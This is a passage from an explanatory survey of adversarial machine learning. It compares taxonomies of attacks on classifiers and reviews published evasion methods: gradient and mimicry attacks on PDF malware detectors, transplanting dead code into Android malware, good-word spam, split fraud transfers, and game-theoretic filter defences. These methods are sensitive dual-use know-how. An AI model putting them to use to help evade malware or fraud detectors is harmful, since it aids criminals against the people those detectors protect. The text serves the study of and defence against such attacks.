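| Source code control | An attacker tampers with the software that trains the detector |
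| Testing data control | A fraudster changes the size of a payment before the detector receives it |
| Query access | A spammer emails his own account to see what the filter accepts |

"Label limit" is an odd item in a list of capabilities because it restricts what the attacker can do. A spammer needs only testing data control to evade a filter, though query access helps.

NIST classifies evasion as an integrity violation, with the code NISTAML.022. Black-box evasion has its own code in the same list, NISTAML.025, although the text treats it as one kind of evasion. According to Vassilev, who co-wrote the taxonomy, the codes should help companies build products that check compliance. If so, how NIST classifies attacks may affect which ones a company has to consider.

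NIST describes evasion as creating "adversarial examples", altered items that resemble the original but receive a different label. This description suits images better than fraud, since ten transfers of $100 don't closely resemble one transfer of $1,000. Splitting a transfer this way does fit NIST's wider definition of an integrity violation, an attack that makes the system fail at its intended task and produce outputs that serve the attacker's objective.

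The history in NIST's taxonomy also appears to misclassify work by Kearns and Li from 1988. NIST gives it as an early example of evasion, but Barreno and colleagues classify it as causative because it concerns an attacker who corrupts part of the training data, which NIST itself calls poisoning.

As of November 2026, NIST had not published a later edition. It had noted an error on the page where the index of attacks begins and intended to correct it in a future revision.

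### How MITRE files evasion

*ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government. It separates tactics, the attacker's purposes at each step, from techniques, the ways he achieves them. The technique "Evade AI Model" covers data crafted so that a model can't identify the contents correctly, as well as deepfakes that a model mistakes for authentic data.

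PromptRiskDB, a separate website that republishes the entry, lists it under the tactics Initial Access, Defense Evasion and Impact. Using a deepfake to pass a face-recognition check provides initial access, and disguising malware to get it past a detector is defence evasion. A split transfer probably belongs under Impact, because the fraudster's final aim is to get the money out. Barreno and colleagues would call all of these exploratory integrity attacks.

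ATLAS also has separate techniques for preparation, such as building a substitute model and crafting the altered data. Each technique has a maturity rating, and evasion has the highest, "Realized", which means real attackers have used it. MITRE also has a Fight Fraud Framework, which Cunningham (2026) lists as a model of fraudsters' tactics and techniques.

### Conflicting definitions

The meaning of "exploratory" has varied from the start. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues described exploratory attackers as trying to discover information about the classifier, for instance by probing it. By 2010 they used the term for any attack that exploits a classifier's mistakes without affecting its training. Huang and colleagues returned to the 2006 wording, although their game also lets an exploratory attacker alter the items to be classified. Naveiro and colleagues use the term for attacks that influence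 the data a working classifier receives but not its training data.

These differences affect which attacks count. The 2006 description poorly fits a spammer who pads his messages with newspaper words, because he learns nothing about the filter. It does fit a rival company that copies a bank's fraud detector by querying it, even if the company never disguises a payment. Naveiro and colleagues' definition clearly covers the spammer. It covers the rival company less clearly, because the company sends data to the working detector but doesn't alter any real payments.

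Sources disagree more about "integrity". Barreno and colleagues define an integrity attack as one that produces false negatives. Naveiro and colleagues, like Gallego Alcalá, restrict the term to attacks that affect only malicious items. NIST's definition depends on whether the classifier's outputs serve the attacker's objective. Ordinary evasion meets all three conditions, so the difference is easy to overlook.

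They differ in a hypothetical attack that Barreno and colleagues describe. A network monitor blocks any computer that sends malicious traffic. An attacker forges the address on his malicious traffic so that it seems to come from an innocent company, and the monitor blocks the company.

In this attack, the monitor correctly classifies the traffic as malicious but blocks the wrong sender, so there is no false negative. Barreno and colleagues call it an availability attack because a legitimate user loses access. Under Naveiro and colleagues' definition, it is an integrity violation because the attacker has altered only malicious traffic. It arguably fits both of NIST's categories, because the monitor does what the attacker wants and somebody else loses a service.

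The case also shows that leaving innocent items unaltered doesn't guarantee that P(x′|−) stays as it was in training. Suppose one of the monitor's features is the number of past attacks from the sender's address. The forged traffic raises that number for the company's next innocent message, even though the attacker doesn't alter that message. A bank that scores payments by the recipient's history has the same problem, because a fraudster could send suspicious payments to an honest shop. So P(x′|−) stays fixed only if the attacker alters only malicious items and those items don't affect the features of innocent ones.

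One solution is to define the term by both an aim and a restriction on what the attacker alters. Gallego and colleagues supply the aim by describing integrity violations as attempts to get malicious items accepted as legitimate. If the attacker must also leave innocent items alone, the term covers good-word spam and excludes the forged address. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the class of items an attacker may alter as a limit on his capability, separate from the violation.

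The definition of "availability" has changed too. In 2006 it covered attacks that caused so many false positives and false negatives that the system became unusable, while the 2010 definition emphasises false positives. Under the earlier definition, a very successful integrity attack could resemble an availability attack. For example, after Dalvi and colleagues' word-adding attack, the filter blocked only legitimate mail, and its owner might reasonably have switched it off.

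### Five attacks compared

The table applies three of the schemes to five attacks:

- **Good-word spam:** a spammer adds innocent words to an advertisement.
- **Split transactions:** a fraudster sends ten transfers of $100 instead of one of $1,000.
- **Poisoned feedback:** spammers open mail accounts and mark one of their own campaigns as legitimate, and the filter trains on their answers.
- **Mass false alarms:** an attacker makes thousands of genuine payments that look suspicious, so that the bank's staff can't review all the alerts.
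- **Model theft:** a rival queries a fraud detector until it can train a copy.

| Attack | Barreno and colleagues (2010) | Does the attacker alter only malicious items? | NIST (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-word spam | Exploratory, integrity, targeted | Yes | Deployment, integrity: evasion |
| Split transactions | Exploratory, integrity, targeted | Yes | Deployment, integrity: evasion, read loosely |
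| Poisoned feedback | Causative, integrity, targeted | No, he changes training labels | Training, integrity: targeted poisoning |
| Mass false alarms | Exploratory, availability, indiscriminate | No, he makes innocent items look malicious | Deployment, availability: no close match |
| Model theft | Exploratory, but neither violation fits | No, he alters no real payments | Deployment, privacy: model extraction |

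Poisoned feedback is more plausible for some filters than others. Huang and colleagues thought that people who train a filter for their own mail would have no reason to mislabel it, but noted that many users of a web-based mail service may be malicious.

The entry for mass false alarms holds only if the payments are genuine. If the attacker used stolen cards instead, the bank's staff would have just as many alerts to review, but the alerts would be correct and he would be altering only malicious items.

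Model theft can also be a step towards evasion. Sethi and Kantardzic divide exploratory attacks into evasion and reverse engineering, but in their own reverse-engineering attack, the attacker copies the classifier to find items that it will accept. MITRE classifies model copying by its purpose. "Extract AI Model" covers copying a model to steal intellectual property or avoid paying for each query, while a different technique covers building a substitute to prepare another attack. The detector's owner may receive the same queries in both cases and be unable to tell which attack is under way.

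### How likely and how costly?

A taxonomy is most useful for specifying who can change what, and when, because this determines which parts of the owner's calculation are still reliable. The owner of a fixed classifier can rely on its false positive rate only if the attacker can't alter innocent items or make them look different. If the attacker can influence the training data, even the owner's original estimates may be wrong.

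But attacks in the same class can have very different effects. Wittel and Wu's padded spam got past SpamBayes about 94% of the time but never past CRM114, although both tests belong to the same class. Barreno and colleagues use their classes to describe only the general pattern of harm to the owner. For example, an integrity attack makes false negatives harmful, and a targeted attack concentrates the harm on a few items. The owner still has to work out how much harm each error does.

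The classes also don't indicate how often an attack happens. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2011 that known attacks by real spammers tended to be exploratory integrity attacks. Sethi and Kantardzic consider exploratory attacks more common than causative ones because attackers can launch them remotely without raising suspicion. Neither paper gives a rate. NIST makes no recommendation about how much risk an organisation should accept, because this depends heavily on the application.

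MITRE's maturity ratings come closest to measuring likelihood, since they separate attacks that criminals have used from those that only researchers have tried. However, a technique that criminals have used once can have the same top rating as one they use every day.

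## From 2013: attacks by optimisation, and the limits on what can be changed

Lowd and Meek, and later Nelson and colleagues, could guarantee how close an attacker would get, given enough attempts, to the smallest change that evades the classifier, but only if the classifier was linear or had a convex region on one side of its boundary. Many classifiers fit neither description. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) gave up this guarantee to develop a method that can attack almost any classifier whose score changes smoothly with its inputs, including neural networks.

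### Following the slope of the score

Write g(x) for the classifier's score, where a higher score means a more suspicious item. The attacker starts with a malicious item x⁰ and looks for the version with the lowest score within a fixed distance of it:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

Here d measures how much the attacker has changed, for example the number of words he has added, and d_max is the most he can change. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer stopped at the smallest change that got past the filter. This attacker keeps going until he reaches d_max, because an item that only just crosses the boundary fails as soon as the owner tightens the threshold.

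To choose his changes, the attacker computes the gradient, which is the slope of the score with respect to each feature. He takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, then computes the gradient again at the new point. If a step takes him outside the permitted region, he moves back to its edge. He stops when the score hardly falls any more. If he doesn't know the classifier, he trains a substitute and follows its gradient instead.

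The attacker's search can fail in two ways. First, the slope may be too small to follow. Neural networks often finish by squeezing a number into a score p between 0 and 1, and the slope of that last stage is p(1 − p). At a score of 0.5 the slope is 0.25, but at 0.9999 it is about 0.0001, or 2,500 times smaller. An attacker may therefore find no usable slope when the network scores a malicious file very close to 1. Second, the search can reach regions with no training data, where scores are close to arbitrary and a substitute model may classify files differently from the real classifier.

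Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that pulls the item towards known innocent ones:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h), within the same distance budget.

The sum runs over n innocent items xᵢ. The function k is large when x is close to xᵢ, h sets how far the pull towards innocent items reaches, and λ sets how strong it is. This is called "mimicry". It gives the attacker a direction to move in where the score is flat, and leads him to regions where the classifier has many innocent examples and its score is more predictable. But the route is less direct, so he may need to make more changes.

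They illustrated the difference by altering a handwritten 3 until a classifier read it as a 7. Without mimicry, the final image barely resembled a 7, although the classifier reliably misread it. Adding mimicry produced an image that looked like a mixture of the two digits.

### Evading a PDF malware detector

For a more realistic test, Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious PDF files and 500 harmless ones, half for training and half for testing. The classifiers counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file. These keywords name the kinds of object inside it. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but not remove any, because the PDF format lets anyone append objects, but removing one tends to corrupt the file. Each classifier's threshold allowed it to block 0.5% of harmless files.

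Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. The attack usually added the keyword "/Linearized" repeatedly, because a linear classifier's gradient is the same everywhere. An SVM with a curved boundary took more added keywords to evade, and neural networks seemed much more robust.

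The neural networks seemed robust mostly because the attack's search failed to find inputs that evaded them. Once Biggio and colleagues added the mimicry term, the attack worked far better against the networks. Against the linear SVM, the term made the attack less successful for the same number of changes, because the attack already worked without it. An attacker with only 100 files and the target's labels for them did nearly as well as one who knew the classifier completely.

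*PDF-Malware* (2021) describes a cruder attack on a neural network trained on files from the same public collection of malware. The infected files contained little except the malicious payload, so the attacker added objects until each file had about as many as a normal document. More than 98% of the altered files evaded detection. The network may have learned mainly that nearly empty documents are dangerous. If so, the attack succeeded as much because of the collection as because of the type of classifier.

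Also in 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that small, carefully chosen changes to an image, which produced what they called "adversarial examples", could make a neural network misclassify it with high confidence. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), researchers have since used the same approach, optimisation by gradient steps, to attack detectors of malicious PDFs and programs as well as image classifiers. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) attacked a small network that classified 98.6% of handwritten digits correctly. When they let each pixel change by up to 15% of its range, a single gradient step cut accuracy to 60.2%, and 20 smaller steps cut it to 32.5%. At 30% of the range, the smaller steps cut accuracy to 0.4%.

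### Why image attacks do not carry over directly

Emails, programs and network connections are harder to alter this way than pictures, because many of their features can change only in whole steps, while following the gradient may mean adding 0.3 of a word. The attacker can pick the permitted change that best matches the gradient, but after rounding, the classifier may again label the item malicious. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, note that surprisingly few researchers had built defences for yes-or-no features, although spam filters and malware detectors often rely on them.

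Features also depend on one another. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that adding a harmless object to a PDF makes the file larger, so an attacker can't add one and also reduce the file size without changing something else. The altered item must also still do its job, since malware that no longer runs is useless to the attacker.

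### Feature space and problem space

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formalised these objections in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The problem space contains real objects z, such as apps or emails. The feature space contains the lists of measurements x that a classifier works on. A feature mapping φ turns an object into its features, so φ(z) = x. Going from features back to an object is hard because several objects can have the same features and some lists of features match no object.

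In a feature-space attack, the attacker edits x directly. In a problem-space attack, he applies a series of transformations T to the object itself, and the features change as a result:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

Here δ is the change the attacker wanted, and η is every other change made to keep the object valid. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features.

Suppose a linear detector gives a malicious app a score of 1.0 and blocks anything above 0. The attacker wants to add a feature with a weight of −1.4, which would lower the score to −0.4. But the code that provides this feature needs a library, and the library's features add 0.6 to the score. The modified app therefore scores 0.2 and the detector blocks it, even though the attack succeeded in feature space.

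A realisable attack, meaning one that someone could carry out on a real object, has to meet four constraints:

- The attacker needs transformations he can actually make. He may be able to add code to an app but not safely delete any.
- The object must keep the behaviour that matters to him. Pierazzi and colleagues suggest checking this with automated tests.
- The object must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
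- The change must survive any processing that takes place before classification. Words in white text on a white background fail here if the filter removes invisible text first.

Pierazzi and colleagues tested DREBIN, a linear detector of Android malware, against an attack designed to meet all four constraints. They cut working pieces of code out of harmless apps and transplanted them into malicious ones. They put each piece behind a condition that is never true, so it never ran, and wrote the condition so that software analysing the code could not easily detect this. They also limited how many new permissions an app could request, because early versions of the attack had added suspiciously many.

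The collection held about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. DREBIN caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, and every altered version that the attack software produced got past it. The software crashed on some apps, so this doesn't show that all detected malware could get through. The attacker also had complete knowledge of the detector. A detector that runs the app and records its behaviour should be unaffected, because the attack is designed to leave that behaviour unchanged.

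They repeated the attack on a version of DREBIN hardened by spreading its weights more evenly, which forces an attacker to change more features. This version caught only 4,108 of the malicious apps before they were altered, and again every successfully altered app evaded it. Having to change more features hardly slowed the attacker down, and most transplants took less than 100 seconds.

Tong and colleagues used an existing program, EvadeML, that can delete and swap objects in a PDF as well as add them. It makes random changes, runs each new version in an isolated test system to check that it is still harmful, and continues from the harmful versions that the detector scores as least suspicious. It needs these scores but no knowledge of how the detector works. Out of 100 malicious files, EvadeML got 84 past one detector and 98 past each of two others.

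The attack got no files past a fourth detector, which used the same 135 features as one of the beaten detectors but recorded only whether each value was zero. Tong and colleagues had not expected this. One likely reason is that raising a count that is already above zero has no effect on such a detector. They tested only files that reliably set off the test system, and another attack might do better.

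Tong and colleagues also found a way around the rule that keywords can't be removed. The PDF format allows a name such as "/JavaScript" to be written as character codes. A PDF reader still processes it as the same name, but a feature extractor that searches for the ordinary spelling misses it. So a limit that holds for one kind of transformation may not hold for another.

### Swapping one feature for another

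Designers often remove features that contribute little, since a classifier with fewer features is less likely to fit noise in its training data. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, found that removing them can help an attacker who has substitutes for the features that remain.

Suppose "money" occurs in 20% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, and "cash" in 8% and 2%. A spammer can replace "money" with "cash" and the advertisement will read much the same. In a naive Bayes filter that uses both words, removing "money" lowers the message's log-odds of being spam by 1.56, but adding "cash" raises them by 1.45, so the swap lowers them by only 0.11. If the designer keeps only the words whose frequencies differ most between the two classes, the filter keeps "money", with a difference of 15 percentage points, and drops "cash", with a difference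 of 6. The same swap then lowers the log-odds by the full 1.56.

Lowd and Meek's cost formula counts this swap as two changes, removing one word and adding another, although it takes the spammer almost no effort. Li and Vorobeychik therefore let the simulated attacker swap equivalent features without penalty, including misspellings such as "claerance" for "clearance".

They tested four types of classifier on two email collections and a set of internet advertisements, using between 5 and 1,000 features. The lowest error tended to require more features when there was an attacker, and free substitution could raise the error much further. Graham's filter, by contrast, had kept "V1agra" as a separate feature, so the disguise backfired.

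The features that best separate malicious from benign inputs in old data can also be the easiest to change. Tong and colleagues give the example of whether a PDF names an author. They attribute such clues to attackers' laziness, and an attacker can add a name at any time.

### Tests on web addresses, network traffic and text messages

Several recent tests work in feature space but are designed to keep altered items valid. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked nine models on data that included phishing and legitimate web addresses. The web-address data had 63 features and 14 rules about which values can occur together. The attack began with gradient steps where the model allowed them, then ran a genetic search, which repeatedly mutates items and keeps the best. The table gives the share of phishing addresses that each of five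 models detected.

| Model | Unaltered | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 97.4% | 16.3% |
| Random forest | 95.9% | 48.3% |
| TabPFNv2 (pretrained on artificial tables) | 97.1% | 25.2% |
| TabICL (pretrained on artificial tables) | 96.7% | 20.2% |
| STG (a neural network) | 93.3% | 56.9% |

XGBoost was the most accurate of these five models on unaltered addresses, but also the easiest to evade when the attacker had full access. When Djilani and colleagues instead attacked it with addresses altered to fool one of the other models, it still caught between 47% and 78% of them.

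Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a language model, as detectors of attacks on a computer network. RoBERTa received each connection's measurements written out as text. The simulated attacker moved every malicious connection part of the way towards the average harmless one:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ,

where μ is that average and ε is the strength of the shift. If a connection sends 10,000 bytes and the harmless average is 2,000, a shift of 0.2 reduces it to 8,400. Atif and Ali kept categories such as the protocol fixed, rounded packet and byte counts to whole numbers, and ruled out negative values. They tested 15,000 altered malicious connections together with 15,000 unaltered harmless ones.

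The F1 scores in the table are theirs. F1 combines the share of attacks a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The detection rates are calculated from the F1 scores and false positive rates.

| Shift towards harmless traffic | XGBoost: F1 (attacks caught) | RoBERTa: F1 (attacks caught) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.997 (99.9%) | 0.994 (99.6%) |
| 0.1 | 0.970 (94.7%) | 0.980 (96.8%) |
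| 0.2 | 0.619 (45.1%) | 0.968 (94.5%) |
| 0.4 | 0.820 (69.9%) | 0.888 (80.6%) |
| 0.7 | 0.655 (49.0%) | 0.925 (86.7%) |

False positive rates stayed at 0.57% for XGBoost and 0.81% for RoBERTa throughout. XGBoost caught more attacks at a shift of 0.4 than at 0.2, so a larger shift does not always help the attacker. Atif and Ali suggest that this happens because connections cross the sharp thresholds in XGBoost's decision trees in different directions as the shift grows.

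RoBERTa's advantage is real for this attack but may not extend to others. The attack didn't target either model's weaknesses, and one designed for RoBERTa could do much more damage. Atif and Ali trained RoBERTa only once but XGBoost four times, and they can't guarantee that anyone could produce the altered traffic. RoBERTa was also several thousand times slower. When they trained both models on one network and tested them on another, with no attacker, RoBERTa raised false alarms on 78% of harmless connections and XGBoost on 27%.

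The same caution applies to Hummel and colleagues' test of a spam filter for text messages. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on the SMS Spam Collection of 5,574 messages, and it classified 98.75% of the test messages correctly. They then altered a small set of spam messages in fixed steps, swapping characters ("network" became "netw0rk"), inserting spaces, and adding a polite phrase such as "Thanks for your time." None of the messages got through, and in most of the examples they display, the estimated probability of spam changed only modestly.

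These are much the same tricks that Graham-Cumming catalogued in 2003, and nobody chose them to defeat this filter. Hummel and colleagues cite earlier research in which carefully designed wording changes did fool related language models, so their result is reassuring only about careless spammers.

### Impossible changes and free ones

Much of the disagreement about these tests is over limiting how far an attacker can move an input in feature space. Tong and colleagues observe that an attacker can insert many instructions that do nothing, which is a large change in feature space but leaves the malware working. Removing a single JavaScript tag is a tiny change but may break the malware. A limit on distance would rule out the insertions and permit the removal.

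Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measured how much impossible changes can exaggerate the danger. They attacked CatBoost, another model built from decision trees, which classified network connections from just four features with 99.7% accuracy. The attacker tried to make 737 malicious connections look harmless. HopSkipJump, a method designed for images, succeeded every time when it could use any values, but it did so by producing impossible connections. Each possible connection state should be marked 0 or 1, yet some of the altered connections had values as high as 247,739.

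Silva and colleagues then repaired the results by rounding the number of bytes and keeping one protocol and one state per connection. The success rate fell to 48.3%, and that of Boundary Attack, another image method, fell from 100% to 12.2%. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review, adds that automated systems or human experts can often spot invalid items, so sending them might expose the attacker.

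But these lower figures understate the danger, because repairing an item after the attack can undo a success that the attacker could have kept by respecting the limits from the start. A2PM, a method built for tabular data, respected them and succeeded 84.5% of the time, in a fraction of a second instead of nearly three minutes. Silva and colleagues also combined the results into a robustness score out of 100 that gives little weight to unrealistic items. In the worst case, CatBoost scored 73 ("robust") against the unrepaired image methods and 13 ("not robust") against the methods adapted to tables. An owner who discards impossible attacks without looking for possible ones may therefore badly overestimate a model's robustness. Even A2PM's figure comes from editing rows in a table, so it doesn't show that an attacker could generate the traffic those rows describe.

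Small budgets, by contrast, make a defence look stronger than it is. The hardened version of DREBIN looked stronger when researchers counted how many features an attacker had to change, but he needed little more than computing time to make those changes. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring effort by distance overestimates such a defence. The budget's effect varies, though. When Djilani and colleagues doubled theirs from 0.5 to 1.0, the two pretrained models detected about as many phishing addresses as before. Giving the attacker 200 rounds of genetic search instead of 50 cut detection by more than half.

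Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the limits that real objects impose. So if no permitted list of features gets past the classifier, no real item will either. This conclusion can't be drawn if the tester has added a distance budget that real attackers don't have. A failed search also doesn't prove that no attack exists. Zeroth Order Optimization, one of the methods Silva and colleagues tried, found no way past CatBoost, but HopSkipJump successfully altered the same connections every time.

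The choice of features also seems to affect how well feature-space tests can stand in for real attacks. Tong and colleagues retrained PDF detectors on simulated feature-space attacks. After retraining, one detector based on file structure stopped 62% of EvadeML's real attacks, while one based on file content stopped all of them.

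## From 2004 to now: classifiers that reason about the attacker

An owner can prepare a classifier for evasion by retraining it on altered items, as Tong and colleagues did with their PDF detectors. In the half of their 2004 paper on the filter owner's reply to the spammer, Dalvi and colleagues instead kept the trained naive Bayes model and changed the calculation that turns a received message into a decision.

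The new calculation replaces P(x′|+) with P_A(x′|+), the share of spam that arrives as x′ once spammers have altered their messages. An owner who knows exactly how spammers choose their disguises can work it out by counting disguised and undisguised spam separately:

P_A(x′|+) = Σ P(x|+) + I(x′) × P(x′|+).

The sum runs over every other message x that a spammer would turn into x′. The last term covers spam that had the features x′ from the start. I(x′) is 1 if a spammer would send such a message unaltered, either because the old filter accepts it or because no disguise is worthwhile, and 0 if they would disguise it. The filter then compares the new odds with the usual threshold.

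Accounting for the spammer's changes can only raise the odds of spam for a message that the old filter accepts, but it can lower them to zero for a message that the old filter blocks. No spammer would choose a blocked message as a disguise, and one who started with it would have changed it if he could. The aware filter therefore accepts some messages because they look like obvious spam, on the assumption that only an honest sender would have left them that way.

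### Working back to the original

The filter can't check every message that might have been the original. Dalvi and colleagues narrow the search by noting that a minimum-cost camouflage contains no unnecessary changes, so undoing any one change must push the score back over the old filter's threshold. In the earlier three-word example, the disguised message scored 1.4 and the threshold was 1.705. Removing even the weakest word, which lowers the score by 0.5, brings the score to 1.9, so the message could be a disguise.

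They also prove that if x′ is the lowest-cost disguise for a message, it is also the lowest-cost disguise for every partly disguised version of that message. The filter can therefore test changes one at a time. If undoing a single change gives a message that no spammer would turn into x′, the filter can ignore every combination that includes that change. The proof assumes that changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it in two steps.

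In their experiments, they counted only originals that were one change away from the received message. This underestimates the amount of disguised spam, but they found that it worked well and took less than 5 milliseconds per email. The table gives the errors on Ling-Spam with a payoff of −10 for blocking a legitimate message.

| Spammer's options | Unaware filter: spam missed / legitimate blocked | Aware filter: spam missed / legitimate blocked |
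|---|---|---|
| Add words | 481 / 2 | 93 / 0 |
| Add words, paying by length | 477 / 2 | 94 / 0 |
| Swap synonyms | 408 / 2 | 164 / 1 |

With no attack, the unaware filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked 2 legitimate ones. The aware filter did slightly better than that even under the word-adding attack. By these counts, its mean utility under attack was 0.936 per message, compared with 0.927 for the unaware filter before the attack and 0.660 during it. Synonym swaps were harder to undo, but the aware filter still caught most of the spam.

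### Why the result looks so good

In this test, the filter's owner moves last and knows the spammer's exact costs, his gain and his method of choosing words, all of which the new filter uses in its calculation. The spammer designs his disguises for the old filter, which he believes is still in use. Almost all of the loss from the word-adding attack was avoidable, because the disguised messages rarely matched legitimate ones.

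A spammer can get through by departing slightly from the expected method. Suppose he adds two more words to the three-word disguise, each lowering the score by another 0.5, from 1.4 to 0.4 in total. Removing the strongest of the five words then raises the score only to 1.6, still below the threshold. As long as the rest of the message contains no stronger innocent word, the filter's calculation finds no original that a spammer would have turned into this message. The filter falls back on the old odds of about 1.5 and accepts the message. The two extra words reduce the spammer's gain of 20 by 2. The attacker that Biggio and colleagues described in 2013, who keeps lowering the score until he reaches his limit on changes, would do this even without knowing that the filter had changed.

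Dalvi and colleagues did let the spammer adapt in a simulation of many rounds, where the filter's utility alternated between two values as the useful words changed. Before each round, the spammer trained his own naive Bayes model on the aware filter's latest decisions and found the best disguises against that model. The owner then replied with a new aware filter, which beat plain naive Bayes in every round. Dalvi and colleagues defend using the spammer's model as a stand-in for the real filter by noting that it performed about as well, so he was not attacking a weak model. But the owner still moved last in each round, with a filter built to answer exactly the disguises it received. They left open how the spammer could best reply to an aware filter.

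### Looking for a point where both sides stop

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues objected that if each side keeps adapting to the other, the game never ends. They looked instead for the equilibrium of a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker moves first, anticipating the owner's reply, and the owner responds after seeing the move. The owner can use this equilibrium to forecast how well a classifier will work once both sides stop adapting, and so decide whether a feature is worth paying for. A lender, for example, might consider checking whether applicants own their homes. The check makes a false claim more expensive, and the lender can rerun the model with the higher cost to estimate the benefit. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the solution is the same as preparing for the worst case.

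In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, neither player sees the other's choice before making his own. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio found that the owner must then choose the classifier at random. Suppose a fraudster can take $100, $500 or $1,000 from a hijacked account. If the bank detects him, he keeps the money but loses an account worth another $1,000. If the bank always flagged payments of $500 or more, he would take $100, and the bank would flag only honest customers. The bank would then have a reason to relax the rule, which would give him a reason to take more.

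The attacker has no reason to prefer any amount if the bank randomly flags payments of $500 or more 40% of the time, only $1,000 payments 50% of the time, and nothing the remaining 10%. The bank then detects a $500 payment 40% of the time and a $1,000 payment 90% of the time, so each of the three amounts is worth $100 to the attacker on average. The probability of each threshold is proportional to the extra reward at that point, $400 and then $500. Dritsoula and colleagues found that this mostly holds in general. The attacker's best strategy is to imitate the distribution of normal behaviour, but only among the patterns that pay him most.

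The theoretical advice that an owner should randomise evenly or not at all comes from a different model. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, proved that if the owner can learn a classifier efficiently from data, an attacker can learn an accurate copy from its answers just as efficiently. Switching between two classifiers at random limits the copy's accuracy. If the two classifiers disagree on 8% of items, the best copy of an even mixture gets 4% of the answers wrong. If their error rates are 4% and 6%, the mixture raises the owner's error rate from 4% to 5%. When they added models of how the attacker uses the copy, Vorobeychik and Li found that even mixing was best against targeted attacks, and using only the more accurate classifier was usually best against indiscriminate ones.

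Research on such games continues. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (2025) cites a 2024 paper by Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues that applies "pessimistic" optimisation to classification. In this approach, the player who moves first assumes that an opponent with several equally good replies will choose the one that harms the first player most.

### The objection to common knowledge

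Dalvi and colleagues' filter and most of the equilibrium models assume common knowledge, meaning that both sides know each other's payoffs and beliefs, and both know that they know. Naveiro and colleagues reject this assumption for security problems, and found only one earlier attempt to relax it, a 2013 paper about predicting numbers rather than classes.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues had offered a partial defence. They argued that data about spam are public, that some costs can be measured, such as the traffic that a network of hijacked computers gives up to avoid detection, and that an owner can rerun the model with other costs. This seems reasonable for planning, but a filter has to make one decision about each message, and ten sets of costs may give ten answers that the owner still has to combine.

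Adversarial risk analysis (ARA), which dates from a 2009 paper by Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, provides a way to combine them. An analyst uses it to advise only one side of a conflict and treats the opponent's choice as an uncertain event. The analyst forecasts that choice with a model of what the opponent wants and believes. Where the analyst is unsure of the opponent's payoffs or beliefs, the model uses a probability distribution instead of a single value.

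### ACRA, step by step

Naveiro and colleagues applied ARA to classifiers in a method called ACRA, published as a preprint in 2018. Like Dalvi and colleagues, they start with a generative model trained on clean data and assume that attackers leave innocent items alone. The filter blocks x′ when

[u(+,+) − u(−,+)] × P(+) × Σ P(x→x′ | x,+) P(x|+) > [u(−,−) − u(+,−)] × P(−) × P(x′|−).

The new quantity is P(x→x′ | x,+), the owner's probability that an attacker with the malicious item x would turn it into x′. The sum includes x′ itself, to cover attackers who leave their items unchanged. ACRA allows these probabilities to take any value from 0 to 1. Under common knowledge, each is either 0 or 1, and the rule becomes Dalvi and colleagues' rule.

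To estimate the probabilities, the owner considers the attacker's decision. Write p_a for the probability, in the attacker's opinion, that the filter will block his item after he makes the change *a*. The expected utility of that change to him is

p_a × u_A(+,+,a) + (1 − p_a) × u_A(−,+,a),

where both payoffs include the cost of the change. He picks the change with the highest expected utility. The owner doesn't know his payoffs or his p_a, so ACRA draws them at random from distributions that represent the owner's uncertainty, finds the best change for an attacker with those values, and repeats this many times. If 300 of 1,000 simulated attackers turn x into x′, the estimate of P(x→x′ | x,+) is 0.3.

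In a small example, a spammer gains 5 if the filter accepts his message and loses 5 if the filter blocks it. He can add "meeting" or "thesis", either of which reduces his payoff by 0.5, or send the message unaltered. He thinks an unaltered message has a 90% chance of being blocked, so its expected payoff is −4. The filter's owner thinks the spammer estimates the chance of being blocked at either 20% or 40% with "meeting", and either 30% or 50% with "thesis". All four combinations are equally likely.

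| His chance of being blocked with "meeting" | His chance with "thesis" | Expected payoff of "meeting" | Expected payoff of "thesis" | He adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 2.5 | 1.5 | "meeting" |
| 20% | 50% | 2.5 | −0.5 | "meeting" |
| 40% | 30% | 0.5 | 1.5 | "thesis" |
| 40% | 50% | 0.5 | −0.5 | "meeting" |

So the owner's probability is 0.75 for "meeting" and 0.25 for "thesis". Suppose half of all mail is spam and his original message makes up 20 of every 1,000 spam messages. Each of the two altered versions also occurs naturally in 1 of every 1,000 spam messages, which spammers send unaltered, and in 2 of every 1,000 legitimate ones. The payoff for blocking a legitimate message is −7, which makes the threshold 4. The odds of spam are

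(0.75 × 20 + 1) / 2 = 8 for the "meeting" version, and

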